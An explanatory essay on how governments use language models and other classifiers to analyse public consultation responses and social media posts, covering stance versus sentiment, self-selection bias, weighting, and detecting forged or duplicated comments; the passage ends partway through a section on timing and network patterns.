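# Using Language Models to Analyse Public Opinion for Policy-Making, and the Risks of Acting on the Results

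## What governments extract from public comments, and how the practice developed

Public bodies regularly hold consultations, in which they formally invite people to comment on their plans. In US federal rulemaking, this process is called notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments for a set period, and must consider them before issuing the final version. Each submission, whether from a parent or a trade association, is called a response. For a long time, civil servants or contractors read the responses on paper and told decision-makers what they contained. Since about 2023, governments have done part of this work with language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow instructions written in ordinary language.

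Governments differ in what they look for in public comments. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, says that US law generally neither asks nor allows agencies to go by public opinion, and that agencies look to comments for substance and technical information. British practice puts more weight on how often a theme comes up. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *Consult*, a description of the UK government's consultation tool by the team that built it, calls the ranking of themes "the key driver of policy recommendations". An American analyst's worst mistake is therefore to miss a good argument that only one person made, while a British analyst's is to miscount the common ones. The difference is less clear in practice, since some US agencies now tally support and opposition too.

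### Sentiment, stance and theme

Suppose a council proposes to ban heavy lorries from a residential street, and a resident writes:

> It is a disgrace that this has taken ten years. My daughter's asthma gets worse every winter because of those lorries. Ban them, and put up cameras, because without enforcement the ban will be useless.

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, usually positive, negative or neutral, and this resident's response is clearly negative. Stance is whether a text supports or opposes a named proposal, whatever its tone, and this resident supports the ban. A theme is an argument, concern or request that recurs across responses. This response mentions the effect of exhaust fumes on health and the need for enforcement, and each is a theme if other residents raise it too.

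A council that mistook sentiment for stance would count this resident as an opponent. This mistake is easy to make because tone is easier to measure than stance, and because people who write to a council are often annoyed, sometimes because a measure they want has been delayed.

Consultation responses are solicited text, written to answer a public body's question about a proposal the respondent knows is at issue. Posts on social media and in forums are unsolicited, so the analyst must first work out whether a post concerns the proposal. "Lorries are killing this town" might come from a supporter of the ban, from someone who wants a bypass instead, or from a resident of some other town. Consult and the tools of US agencies process solicited text, which is easier to analyse.

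### From scissors to written instructions

Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that "contractors would literally photocopy comments, clip them out and sort them". *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (Parker, Miracle and colleagues, 2024) describes a more orderly, modern manual process for US environmental reviews. Staff number each letter and record who sent it and when. They go through the whole text and mark every passage that makes a distinct point, leaving out greetings and signatures. They then give each passage its own number and a subject, such as hydrology or waste management, so that the right specialist sees it. Parker and colleagues, who work at a US Department of Energy laboratory,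 call the work tedious and prone to error and inconsistency, which matters when people treat human analysis as the standard.

A classifier is any system that assigns texts to categories, and the simplest kind uses a word list. Someone gives each word on the list a value, such as +1 for "welcome" and −1 for "disgrace", and a program adds up the values in each text. With a typical list, the lorry response scores −3 because it contains "disgrace", "worse" and "useless". The method needs no training examples, costs almost nothing to run, and produces scores that anyone can check by hand.

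But a tone score doesn't show what the tone is aimed at, so it cannot give stance. Scoring with a simple word list also ignores how words combine, so "I have no objection and see no harm in it" scores −2. Irony causes the opposite error, and "Wonderful, another ten years of lorries" scores +1. General-purpose lists are also misleading on grim subjects. In a consultation on cancer screening, nearly every response will contain "cancer", "pain" or "death", and the scores will make the public seem gloomy whatever people think of the screening.

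Classifiers trained on labelled examples deal with some of this. People label several hundred or several thousand responses by hand, a program adjusts its weights to match those labels as closely as it can, and analysts run it on the rest. The classifier can learn stance if the labels record it, and it can learn that "no objection" goes with support if the examples include enough cases. An early tool at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) worked this way. According to HHS's *Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing*, staff defined the categories and gave the software sample documents; in another mode, the software formed its own groups. HHS said the first test saved one pilot agency millions of dollars.

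A classifier trained to recognise opposition to a lorry ban learns words such as "deliveries" and "diversion", which are no help on a rule about quarantine. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, gave this as their reason for moving on from custom-trained classifiers. They wrote in HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in the department's inventory of AI systems, that such classifiers may not transfer to future rules, because each rule brings its own discussions and arguments. A new set of comments would then have to be labelled for each rule.

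Between the two approaches, agencies used neural networks already trained on general English text. The CDO Council (2021), a body of US federal chief data officers, ran a pilot with agencies including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Forest Service. Its tools found topics within comments, grouped duplicates and near-duplicates, and grouped comments that expressed similar ideas in different words. In one illustration, 9 comments represented 267. The council reported that the pretrained models performed well across agencies whatever the technical content, which removed much of the transfer problem for grouping. Grouping does less than labelling, though, because a person still has to look at the comments in each cluster to name it and identify its stance.

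Language models can start classifying responses without labelled examples. The analyst writes a prompt that names the proposal, explains what counts as support, opposition or neutrality, and asks for one label per response. To switch from a proposal about lorries to one about quarantine, the analyst rewrites a paragraph of the prompt. Because these models process words in context, they seldom mislabel negated statements, and they mislabel ironic ones less often than the older methods did. They typically fail in other ways, several of which Parker and colleagues encountered.

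Parker and colleagues asked models to split letters about environmental reviews into separate quotations and sort those by subject. On one short letter, six models, among them GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 2, came close to the human result. They missed the comments that fell outside the scope of the review, which can only be judged from project details that the prompt had not explained. On another letter, which looked much like the ones that had gone well, every model failed, returning email headers, a digital signature and contact details but not the actual argument. Parker and colleagues suspected that the step which fetched passages from the document for the model was sensitive to clutter. The models date from early 2024 or before and are several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how often a tool of late 2026 would fail. This kind of failure is still worth checking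 for, because the output was a neat table whether or not it included the letter's argument.

The same team also used the older method of training a language model on labelled sentences, in this case to classify each sentence as a genuine comment or not. Accuracy was markedly higher when the training sentences resembled the test sentences, another example of the transfer problem. One version found 91% of the genuine comments but recognised only 17% of the sentences that were not comments, so it let most of the padding through. Parker and colleagues call the accuracies high. That is defensible for their purpose, since readers can discard padding but cannot answer comments they never receive. But this version would be useless for counting comments, because the total would include most of the padding.

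A less obvious drawback of working by prompt is that an agency can produce a percentage without anyone having labelled a single response. Anyone can inspect a word list, and a trained classifier comes with a labelled sample on which to test it, but a prompt comes with neither. The CDC's inventory entry for its stance tool lists documentation of the training and evaluation data as missing or not available.

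### The Grand débat national

France carried out a large machine analysis of public comments in 2019, before prompted models were in use. In December 2018, during the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) protests, an association of rural mayors opened notebooks in town halls for people to write down their grievances. The government took up the idea and on 14 January 2019 launched the Grand débat national, which added local meetings and an online platform. Ploux, in lecture slides on the analysis of the debate, reports about 19,247 notebooks from some 16,500 of the country's 34,945 communes. People wrote in the notebooks without set questions, while the platform asked questions on four broad subjects and drew hundreds of thousands of answers.

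Different firms handled the handwritten and the online material. The national library and a digitisation company, Numen, scanned the notebooks. A contractor then transcribed them and a consortium led by the consultancy Roland Berger analysed the text, according to a written answer from the government to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The consortium's software, from the company Cognito, built up a dictionary of categories as it worked through the contributions, rather than starting from a fixed list. The polling company OpinionWay and its AI partner Qwam handled the online answers. Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank that took a favourable view of the method, put the processing time at about two weeks.

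Most criticisms of the debate had nothing to do with software. Courant (2019), writing as the debate closed, sorted them into complaints about its organisation, its reach and its political use. The government had launched it in a hurry and deliberately sidelined the national commission that normally oversees public debates. People contributed monologues and debated little. The protesters had mainly demanded a mechanism of direct democracy, but they got a consultation. A yellow-vest collective set up a rival platform, the Vrai débat ("real debate"), and another platform was aimed at the young people who seemed to be missing from the official channels.

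Two years later, in *For more transparency in the automatic analysis of public consultations*, Bellet, Denis, Gilleron and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the official results from the answers to the open questions and found it impossible. They had the texts, because the government had released the platform contributions as open data. They presumably lacked a record of the many small decisions made in turning answers into percentages, such as which phrasings to merge, how broad to make a category, and what to do with an answer that fits two. As Bellet and colleagues point out, the many methods for this task rest on different assumptions, so nobody can infer the choices from the result.

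*Methodology of an analysis of the Grand Débat National* (2021) showed that a more open procedure was feasible. It describes an independent, semi-automated analysis of the online answers that aimed to extract the most widespread opinions. The steps used to prepare the data were also published. Publishing them does not make the findings right, but it lets readers challenge them, which they could not do with the official synthesis.

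### Who uses these tools

Britain's main system is Consult, part of a suite of civil-service AI tools called Humphrey. It was first used live on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which received just over 2,000 responses to six open questions. Consult proposed themes, officials refined them, and the tool then assigned responses to them. The UK government announced this in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* on 14 May 2025, and said Consult would be used on major consultations "soon". But by September 2026 the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence was still testing it on a small number of live consultations, had closed it to new ones, and planned a wider release for 2027.

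American use is more scattered, and much of the public information about it comes from agencies' published inventories of AI systems. HHS ran one of the earlier language-model pilots on comments about a proposed rule to improve Head Start, the federal programme for young children from poor families. The model tagged segments of comments by topic, sentiment and intent (such as a question or a suggestion) and drafted a summary for each topic. Policy experts had chosen most of the topics, and specialists reviewed the comments and reworked the drafts. According to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, the department retired the system in February 2024.

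The CDC has built two tools for analysing public comments. The first, begun in February 2023, clusters similar comments, and staff still go through every comment afterwards (HHS, *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review*). The second, begun in July 2023 with a proposed change to the foreign quarantine rules, identifies commenters' stances. HHS (2024) listed it in its inventory at the "implementation and assessment" stage. Lee (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, that by August 2026 the agency was using a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule.

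Lee also found that the U.S. Department of Transportation was using agentic AI, a model that carries out a sequence of steps by itself, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Sentiment is an odd thing for a regulator to measure, because the law directs regulators to consider the arguments in comments. The department's plan for 2026–27, *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, includes an "Enterprise AI Public Comment Processing Analyzer" for use across the department.

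A more ambitious plan, for a deregulation tool called SweetREX, became public in August 2025 while the tool was still in development. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the plan, the tool could pick rules to repeal, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments on it and write the final rule, with human oversight at the agency's discretion. It would therefore analyse comments as part of a process already aimed at repeal.

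### Volume, cost and delay

The argument for using language models to analyse comments starts from the growth in their number, which is not much disputed. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the comments published on regulations.gov, the website most US agencies use. Rulemaking comments averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Agencies did not open more dockets (the public file for a rule) to match. A few dockets attract very large organised responses, and this happens more often than it used to.

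Reported counts can overstate how many comments an agency received. In 2026 reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, but the true figure was about 164,000, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). The count was inflated because the comment form let anyone state how many people a submission represented and added that number to the total. The website's operator removed the question that September.

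Still, reading 164,000 comments at five minutes each would take one person some 13,700 hours, or ten people most of a year. Many will be copies, which reduces the work, but someone has to identify them. Few rules draw nearly as many comments. The 47,000 comments on the proposed 2027 payment rates for private Medicare plans were a record for the agency concerned, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *47,000 comments on MA payment rule for 2027 breaks CMS record*. A few people can read every comment on a typical docket, so the argument from volume hardly applies there.

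The British government runs about 500 consultations a year and estimates that analysing them takes 75,000 staff days and costs £20 million, or 150 days and £40,000 for an average consultation. When outside consultants analyse a large one, the work can take months and cost up to £100,000. The Incubator's early tests suggested that Consult would do the same analysis in hours, at a four-hundredth of the cost.

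These savings are an upper limit, because the £20 million is the whole estimated cost of the present process and officials will still have to check what the tool produces. In the Scottish trial a reviewer took a median of 23 seconds per response. Even at that pace, 100,000 responses would need about 640 hours, which is presumably why the UK government expects officials to stop checking every response on the largest consultations. American estimates are more modest. The agency that runs Medicare expected a contractor's AI tool to cut the time and resources for reviewing comments on two annual health insurance documents by 25%, according to HHS's *Review Regulatory Comments*.

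One of those two documents is a rule whose comments the agency had already been sending out for analysis. NORC's *ACA Public Comment Review and Management (2024 & 2025)* describes how the research organisation sorted and synthesised the comments over two successive winters. This matters for judging the use of language models, because the alternative is often a contractor. An essay on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that agencies frequently hire firms to read and summarise comments, and that AI changes the scale and speed of this existing delegation. Officials who worry that AI will make them lose touch with the responses may already have lost touch by relying on contractors.

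The best argument for the practice, to the extent that it holds, is that it helps respondents whose points would otherwise be overlooked. An office with too many responses and a deadline will skim, take a sample, or focus on the organisations it knows, so it is likely to miss a useful fact on the fourth page of a long letter from an unknown person. Software can process every page of every letter. Scottish officials also thought that Consult made the analysis more consistent, because individual analysts had less opportunity to project their preconceptions onto the responses. However, consistency helps only if the labels are right. Different readers make different mistakes, some of which offset one another, while a model can make the same mistake in every response that contains a particular phrase.

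## Deciding whether the text can answer the policy question

A council that has received 3,000 responses about its lorry ban might want to learn three quite different things from them:

- which arguments exist (has anyone noticed that the diversion runs past a school?)
- how common a view is among the people who wrote
- how common it is among the people who live in the town

A finding about respondents can easily turn into a claim about all residents without anyone lying. For example, "62% of respondents oppose the ban" in the analysis becomes "most residents oppose the ban" in the press release.

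The council can use the responses to find arguments about the ban and, if the labels are right, to measure how respondents are split. It cannot use the responses alone to measure how residents are split, because of self-selection: respondents chose to write, and they probably care more about the ban than their neighbours do. To estimate the split among residents, the council needs a probability sample, in which every resident has a known chance of selection, or an adjustment whose assumptions it can defend.

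Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a British practitioner's blog post, points out that AI can help officials understand what participants said but cannot make those participants typical of everyone the decision affects. A better language model therefore does not remove this bias. Collecting more responses doesn't either, because it reduces only random error, so a very large consultation can give a precise answer about the wrong people. The post also passes on a common complaint about planning consultations, that a few directly affected residents outweigh everyone else. The usual reply is to ask how anyone knows that the silent are a majority.

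### Who is on the platform

Social media posts represent public opinion less well than consultation responses do, because people are left out at more stages. Some people don't use the platform, and many users never post. YouTube and Facebook are the most widely used platforms in the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026). But much of the research on public opinion uses X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit, where text is easier to collect.

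Sanya (2026), in *Using machine learning to build public policy agenda from social media conversations*, derived a list of issues for Uganda's policy agenda from 56,737 tweets collected during an election campaign in 2020–21. The method assumes, as Sanya states, that all interest groups will use social media or the web to raise what matters to them. That is very hard to believe when only about 5.6% of Ugandans used social media at the time. The tweets may well contain real problems that a ministry should know about, but a ranking of those problems by frequency reflects the priorities of a small, connected minority.

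### Counting posts and counting people

Among those who do post, a few often write most of the text. Suppose 1,000 people in the town write 10,000 posts about the lorry ban. Fifty of these people (5%) write 6,000 of the posts (60%), and most of those fifty oppose the ban. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that opponents and supporters post equally often, both among the fifty and among the other 950, and that the classifier makes no mistakes.

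| | Users | Users opposed | Posts | Posts opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy posters | 50 | 40 | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 285 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 325 (32.5%) | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) |

A majority of the posts oppose the ban, and two thirds of the people who posted do not. The size of the gap follows a simple rule:

share of posts opposed − share of users opposed = covariance of (posts per user, opposition) ÷ average posts per user

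Here opposition is 1 for a user who opposes the ban and 0 for one who doesn't. The covariance is 2.75 and the average user writes 10 posts, so the gap is 2.75/10 = 0.275, or 27.5 percentage points. Under this rule, the gap would be zero if the fifty had the same views as everyone else, however much they wrote.

The remedy is to work out one stance per account and count accounts. Analysts can only do this if they keep an identifier for each account, even a scrambled one, so they need to plan for it when they collect the data.

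Even the 32.5% describes only the 1,000 people who posted. If the town has 20,000 adults, the true share opposed could be anything from 1.6%, if nobody else objects, to 96.6%, if everybody else does. The posts cannot narrow that range without an assumption about the other 19,000 adults.

Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, shows the same gap with real people. The data come from the American National Election Studies, large surveys that ask a representative sample of US citizens which platforms they use, how often they post about politics and how they voted. Törnberg weighted each user by posting frequency to estimate the partisan balance of posts as well as users. On Twitter/X in 2024, users still leaned slightly Democratic, while posts had a modest Republican majority. Democrats had led among posts by about 45 percentage points in 2020, so the balance of posts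 swung by around 50 points in four years. These figures are approximate because people gave only rough reports of how often they post, but the swing is too large to be an artefact of rounding.

Changes in who posts can distort the trend in social media data as well as the level, although social media tracking is often defended on the grounds that the trend is sound. Anyone who tracked support for a Democratic policy by counting posts on Twitter/X from 2020 to 2024 would have seen it collapse, and much of the collapse would have come from a change in who was posting. Törnberg also found that, on both Facebook and Twitter/X, people who felt warmest towards their own party and coldest towards the other posted about politics most often, while moderates posted least.

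The concentration of posting and attention varies by topic, so analysts have to measure it each time. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 15,767 tweets from 8,148 accounts over eight days in March 2026, an average of fewer than two tweets per account. Posting was spread widely, but the top 1% of accounts, 81 in total, drew 61.5% of all engagement. An analyst who weighted those tweets by likes and shares, assuming that popular posts represent more people's views, would mostly have measured what those 81 accounts posted.

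### Silence, moderation and tone

Even counting each account once misses people on the platform who keep their opinions to themselves. The "spiral of silence", an old theory in communication research, holds that people who think they are in the minority speak up less, which makes their view look even rarer and discourages others who share it. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) looked for this effect on Reddit in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*. On r/politics, a very large forum for US political news, 74.4% of the content people shared leaned liberal, but only 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal.

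The researchers then surveyed members of twelve political forums about contentious topics that members agreed were fit for discussion there, and received 439 responses. Participants who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority. Members were more willing to voice minority views in forums that they saw as diverse, and less willing in forums with stricter moderation. Zhao and colleagues had expected active moderation to make people with minority views feel safer. These are associations in a fairly small survey, so they do not prove that moderation silences anyone, but they suggest that two forums with the same mix of opinion could produce different mixes of text.

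People who speak publicly may also misstate how strongly they feel. *Silence and Noise* (2026) compared private opinions with public statements on a seven-point scale and found a larger gap among people who felt little support around them. Some understated strong views and others exaggerated weak ones. The study excluded people who publicly took the opposite side, so it measures only changes in strength. When a post misstates the strength of its writer's opinion, a model will misjudge how strongly the writer feels even if it reads the text perfectly.

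Forum rules also affect what people post. Submissions to r/politics must link to articles from approved news organisations, so users cannot start a thread there to complain about a local bus route unless one of those outlets has covered it. An analyst therefore cannot infer from the absence of such threads that riders are satisfied with the route.

Tone towards a topic is also a poor guide to views on a policy. In 2019 a racist photograph of Virginia's governor came to light, and social media users condemned him almost unanimously. Zhao and colleagues cite a poll which found that most Virginians, and Black Virginians especially, were more in favour of the governor staying in office. People could be disgusted by the photograph without wanting him to resign, and a sentiment score would have measured only the disgust.

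### How posts compare with surveys

Researchers have been comparing tweets with polls since at least 2010. That year O'Connor and colleagues, in *From Tweets to Polls*, counted positive and negative words in tweets about topics such as jobs and Barack Obama, smoothed the results over time and compared them with US polls from 2008 and 2009. Some correlations with consumer confidence and presidential approval were strong, at up to about 0.8, but the tone of tweets did not follow the polls on the 2008 presidential race. Many researchers then used Twitter to forecast elections. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *No, You Cannot Predict Elections with Twitter*, objected that nearly all of them had made their "predictions" after the result was known, when they could choose which tweets to collect and what to count as a vote, and that most had not considered who uses Twitter.

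Mellon and Prosser (2017) compared Twitter and Facebook users with other people in a random sample of the British population. The users were younger, better educated and more likely to support Labour. These differences are a warning against treating users as representative, and the study is usually cited for that reason. It is also a strong argument for weighting social media data by demographics, because the differences in political attitudes and behaviour mostly disappeared once Mellon and Prosser controlled for age, gender and education.

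Recent work has replaced word lists with language models. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared countries' scores in two large international surveys with scores that fine-tuned models had derived from about 10 billion geolocated tweets, without demographic weighting. For religion, the correlation between tweets and survey was 0.58. For mental and subjective well-being it was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the tweets accounted for about 6% of the variation between countries. For physical health it was 0.50 or 0.23, depending on whether the researchers averaged each country's years or kept them separate.

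In the well-being study, happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety in tweets moved together almost perfectly across countries. An analyst without survey data could easily have taken this as proof that the measure worked, but the tweets matched the surveys only weakly. Iacus and colleagues do not regard the weak match as a failure, because in their view tweets capture what people express in public, while surveys capture what they report when asked. That seems right, and it is also why a ministry can't substitute one for the other. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), an analysis of 2.6 billion posts by US county, rightly presents its results as patterns among geolocated tweets, not among residents.

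The strongest result in favour of weighting comes from Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a version of GPT-4o read the profiles and recent posts of X users and picked the most likely age group, sex, ethnicity, income, 2020 vote and 2024 vote for each. Cerina searched for people discussing everyday trending topics as well as politics, to avoid a sample of enthusiasts, and set quotas for each type of person. A statistical model then estimated voting intentions for every combination of characteristics, and post-stratification weighted each combination by its share of the real population:

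estimate for the population = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × estimated share within the group)

In the town, for example, 800 of the 1,000 people who posted might be under 45, with 205 of them opposed to the ban, and the other 200 might be 45 or older, with 120 opposed. If the town's adults divide equally between the two age groups, the estimate is half of 25.6% plus half of 60%, or about 43%. This is the third figure from the same posts, after 60% and 32.5%.

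Cerina's final poll, with just over 1,050 users, predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.). Only six states changed hands between 2020 and 2024, so copying the 2020 map would have got 45 right, and the model also used past results. Still, it got five of the six changes right, and its average error on state margins was about the same as the average pollster's. It also had serious faults. It estimated a national swing to the Republicans of 2.5 points when the real one was 5.9. Among Hispanic voters it estimated a shift of 1.1 points, while the polls averaged 18.9, perhaps because the language model tended to label right-leaning Hispanic users as white. Its 90% intervals, which should have contained about 90% of the results, contained 61%.

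To do the same for a policy, a government would have to assume that within each group, people who post think like people who don't. Mellon and Prosser's finding gives some support to this assumption for users and non-users in general. Törnberg's figures and the spiral of silence count against it for people who post about politics, since strength of feeling and fear of disapproval affect posting, and Cerina weighted by neither. In the town, if older people who dislike the ban are more likely to post about it than older people who welcome it, the 43% is too high, and census tables won't show the error.

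Elections are also the easiest case, because past vote predicts the next vote very well, official results are available for weighting, and the outcome shows within weeks how accurate the estimates were. A lorry ban has no past vote, and the council can check an estimate of support only by running a survey, which could have answered the question in the first place. Weighted estimates from posts may still be useful between surveys as an early sign of change, with occasional surveys to check them.

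### What eleven policy researchers made of Reddit

The evidence is more encouraging for finding arguments. A group at Princeton built a tool that takes a policy topic and the user's choice of Reddit forums, uses a language model to pull out relevant quotations and group them into themes, and counts the quotations under each theme. *PolicyPulse* (Colby, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025), the group's first report on the tool, compared its themes with those in two published reports. The tool found 11 of the 15 themes (73%) in a World Meteorological Organization report on climate change and 16 of the 19 (84%) in a Pew report on children and social media.

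Eleven experienced policy researchers then spent 10 to 15 minutes on one of these topics with the tool and the same time on the other with their usual methods. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants collected two more themes on average with the tool. Seven of the eleven rated its speed positively, and eight its ease of analysis. A caption in the paper calls the process "an order of magnitude faster", but two extra themes in the same time don't support that claim. One participant said that gathering public opinion takes up about 10% of a policy project, so even a large speed-up there saves little overall. Data quality got the fewest positive ratings. The participants wanted to know the age, race, gender and location of the people posting, which Reddit doesn't record.

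Liu and colleagues responded with a second, much larger study, on what Americans think AI will do to the economy. They started from 25,691 English-language forums, kept the largest fifth, and had a model rate each forum's relevance to the topic and to the US population from its name and description. That left 288 forums and about 5.5 million entries, from which the model extracted 122,191 quotations. In August 2025 they also had a chatbot interview 1,058 US adults, recruited on the online platform Prolific, for up to half an hour each. The interviewees gave their demographic details, and more than half had a bachelor's degree or higher, so they were not representative of the country either.

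For comparison, two researchers read six reports by organisations such as Gallup, Pew and the World Economic Forum and listed 22 themes. The Reddit analysis and the interviews each contained 16 of them, though not the same 16. Both also contained themes that the reports lacked, including universal basic income, labour rights and the problems of freelancers. The exact scores deserve little weight, because the researchers decided what counted as a match and the six reports did not all cover quite the same subject. But the result is good for a method meant to find out what people are talking about.

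Four themes were missing from both sources: more funding for AI research, tax incentives for AI, the belief that AI will hardly affect one's own job, and the belief that it might reduce bias in hiring. All four are views of people who are relaxed or hopeful about AI. Four themes are limited evidence, but the pattern makes sense because people seldom start a thread to say that they are not worried, whereas researchers can ask them directly in a survey.

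The two sources differed much more in how often themes appeared than in which themes appeared. Government's role accounted for 1.3% of the Reddit quotations and 26.5% of those from the interviews, mainly because the chatbot asked about it. Within that subject, universal basic income was the most common theme on Reddit, with 28.4% of quotations. In the interviews it came fifth, with 8.5%, and calls for regulation came first. The workflow grouped the quotations separately for each source, so the categories do not match exactly. Even so, a minister who read only the Reddit ranking would get a different idea of what the public wants from government than one who read only the interview ranking. Neither ranking comes from a random sample, and Liu and colleagues say that their themes are not population-level estimates. They also left out sentiment, partly because a single sentence often expresses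 only part of what its writer feels.

### When "arguments, not votes" is a good answer

Officials who run consultations usually reply that they are seeking arguments, not votes, so it does not matter who took part. This reply has considerable merit. If one haulier points out that the diversion crosses a bridge with a weight limit, the council needs to know, whether or not that haulier is typical. An open invitation is better than a survey at finding such a person. A random sample of 1,000 residents might include no hauliers at all, and the people writing a questionnaire can't ask about a bridge they have never heard of. Consultation Guru makes a similar point about citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. It says they struggle to represent every interest in a community, and that one stakeholder's insight has often been enough to swing an argument.

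The reply holds as long as officials judge each argument on its merits, regardless of how many people made it. It fails once the number of people making an argument affects what happens next, as it can when Consult ranks themes or the CDC's tool sorts commenters by stance. Anyone who ranks or tallies responses is treating them partly as votes, so it matters a great deal who wrote them. An official who drops every theme with fewer than ten mentions to keep the summary short is also treating responses partly as votes, though less visibly.

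The list of arguments in the reply may also be incomplete, because it leaves out people who didn't write in because they never heard of the consultation or were content with the proposal. Reading the responses won't reveal these gaps. Officials can look for some of them by listing who the proposal affects before they open the responses, then checking which of those groups wrote in and telephoning a few that did not.

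If a decision depends on how many people support something, the council should pay for a survey. The researchers in Liu's first study put the cost of listening sessions and surveys at between $4,000 and $80,000, and the cost of the tool at less than $1,000, so the council may be tempted to rely on the text instead. As a simple precaution, it can draft the main sentence of the report before anyone runs a model. The responses may be enough if the subject of that sentence is "respondents", but not if it is "residents" or "the public".

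## Removing bots, forged names and duplicate texts before counting

Any statement about "respondents" assumes that each response came from a person who meant to send it. That assumption failed in 2017, when the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 the New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign supporting the repeal that produced about 8.5 million comments, and marketing firms hired to recruit supporters had attached people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had used software to send some 7.7 million comments under invented names.

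### What makes a response fake

A response is forged if it carries the name of someone who did not agree to it or does not exist. People who forge responses in bulk usually use bots, programs that fill in a form or send an email automatically.

Wording alone does not make a response a forgery. A campaign response, which a group organises and many people send, can match 5,000 others word for word and still be genuine. A resident who asks a chatbot to turn angry notes into a letter is also a genuine respondent. People who find writing hard or are writing in a second language gain most from such help, so an official who discards every response that sounds like a language model would exclude many of them.

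People are poor at spotting machine-written comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, sent a federal website 1,001 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He generated them with GPT-2, an early language model whose writing was very weak by the standards of 2026. Volunteers who later tried to tell these comments from human ones did no better than chance.

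Some responses fall between genuine and fake. A vaping firm offered financial incentives for submissions to an Irish consultation, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, Government told* (2024). Someone who takes the money is a real person and may believe every word they submit. No technical check will reveal the payment, but an analyst who learns of it should keep the response and report the payment alongside it.

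### Copies and near-copies

Analysts normally start with exact duplicates, because these are the easiest to find. A program removes capitals, punctuation and extra spaces, then reduces each text to a short code called a hash. Identical texts get identical codes, so the program can sort a million responses quickly. It misses any copy in which the sender changed a word. It also groups short answers that people wrote independently, such as "I agree". The program should therefore group duplicates without deleting them, and keep a record of who sent each one.

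To find near-duplicates, an analyst needs a measure of how much two texts overlap. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, splits each text into overlapping runs of a few words and compares the two sets:

similarity = runs found in both texts ÷ distinct runs found in either text

Suppose a residents' group circulates this sentence about the lorry ban:

> Please ban heavy lorries from our street because the fumes are harming local children.

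The sentence has 14 words, and so 12 runs of three words. If one resident changes "local" to "my", the two versions share 10 runs out of a total of 14, which gives a similarity of 0.71. A program that groups everything above 0.5 will put them together. Another resident asks a language model to say the same thing in fresh words:

> Keep big trucks off this road. Kids living here breathe in exhaust all day.

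The two texts make the same request for the same reason, but they share no words, so their similarity is 0. A language model can write thousands of such versions, each as different from the others as from the original.

Comparing meanings instead of words would match reworded copies, but it would also match texts from people who independently hold the same opinion. A model can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The two sentences about lorries would get similar numbers, and so would a sentence from a parent who has the same worry but has never heard of the campaign. Shared wording is evidence of copying, and rewording removes it. The texts then have only an opinion in common, and the analysis is meant to find people who share an opinion. No choice of similarity threshold solves this problem.

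Cruder attempts to disguise duplicate comments can be detected. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments to the FCC that a program had apparently assembled by picking from a set of synonyms for each phrase. Few were identical, but they made the same points in the same order, which Kao could see once he had grouped them.

Jaccard similarity can miss template text pasted into a longer letter. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports a study that found template text from an industry-led campaign in 26% of individual submissions to a consultation on vaping. If someone pastes the 14-word sentence about lorries into a letter with 400 distinct runs, the Jaccard similarity is only 12/400, or 0.03. The analyst should instead measure the share of the template's runs that appear in the letter, which here is 12 out of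 12. The analyst can then set the pasted passage aside and read what the sender added, which may include a fact that nobody else has mentioned.

### Timing and network patterns

A consultation website can log the time of each submission and the internet (IP) address of the device or server that sent it. Thousands of responses from a handful of addresses in one night suggest that a program sent them, even if each one is worded differently.

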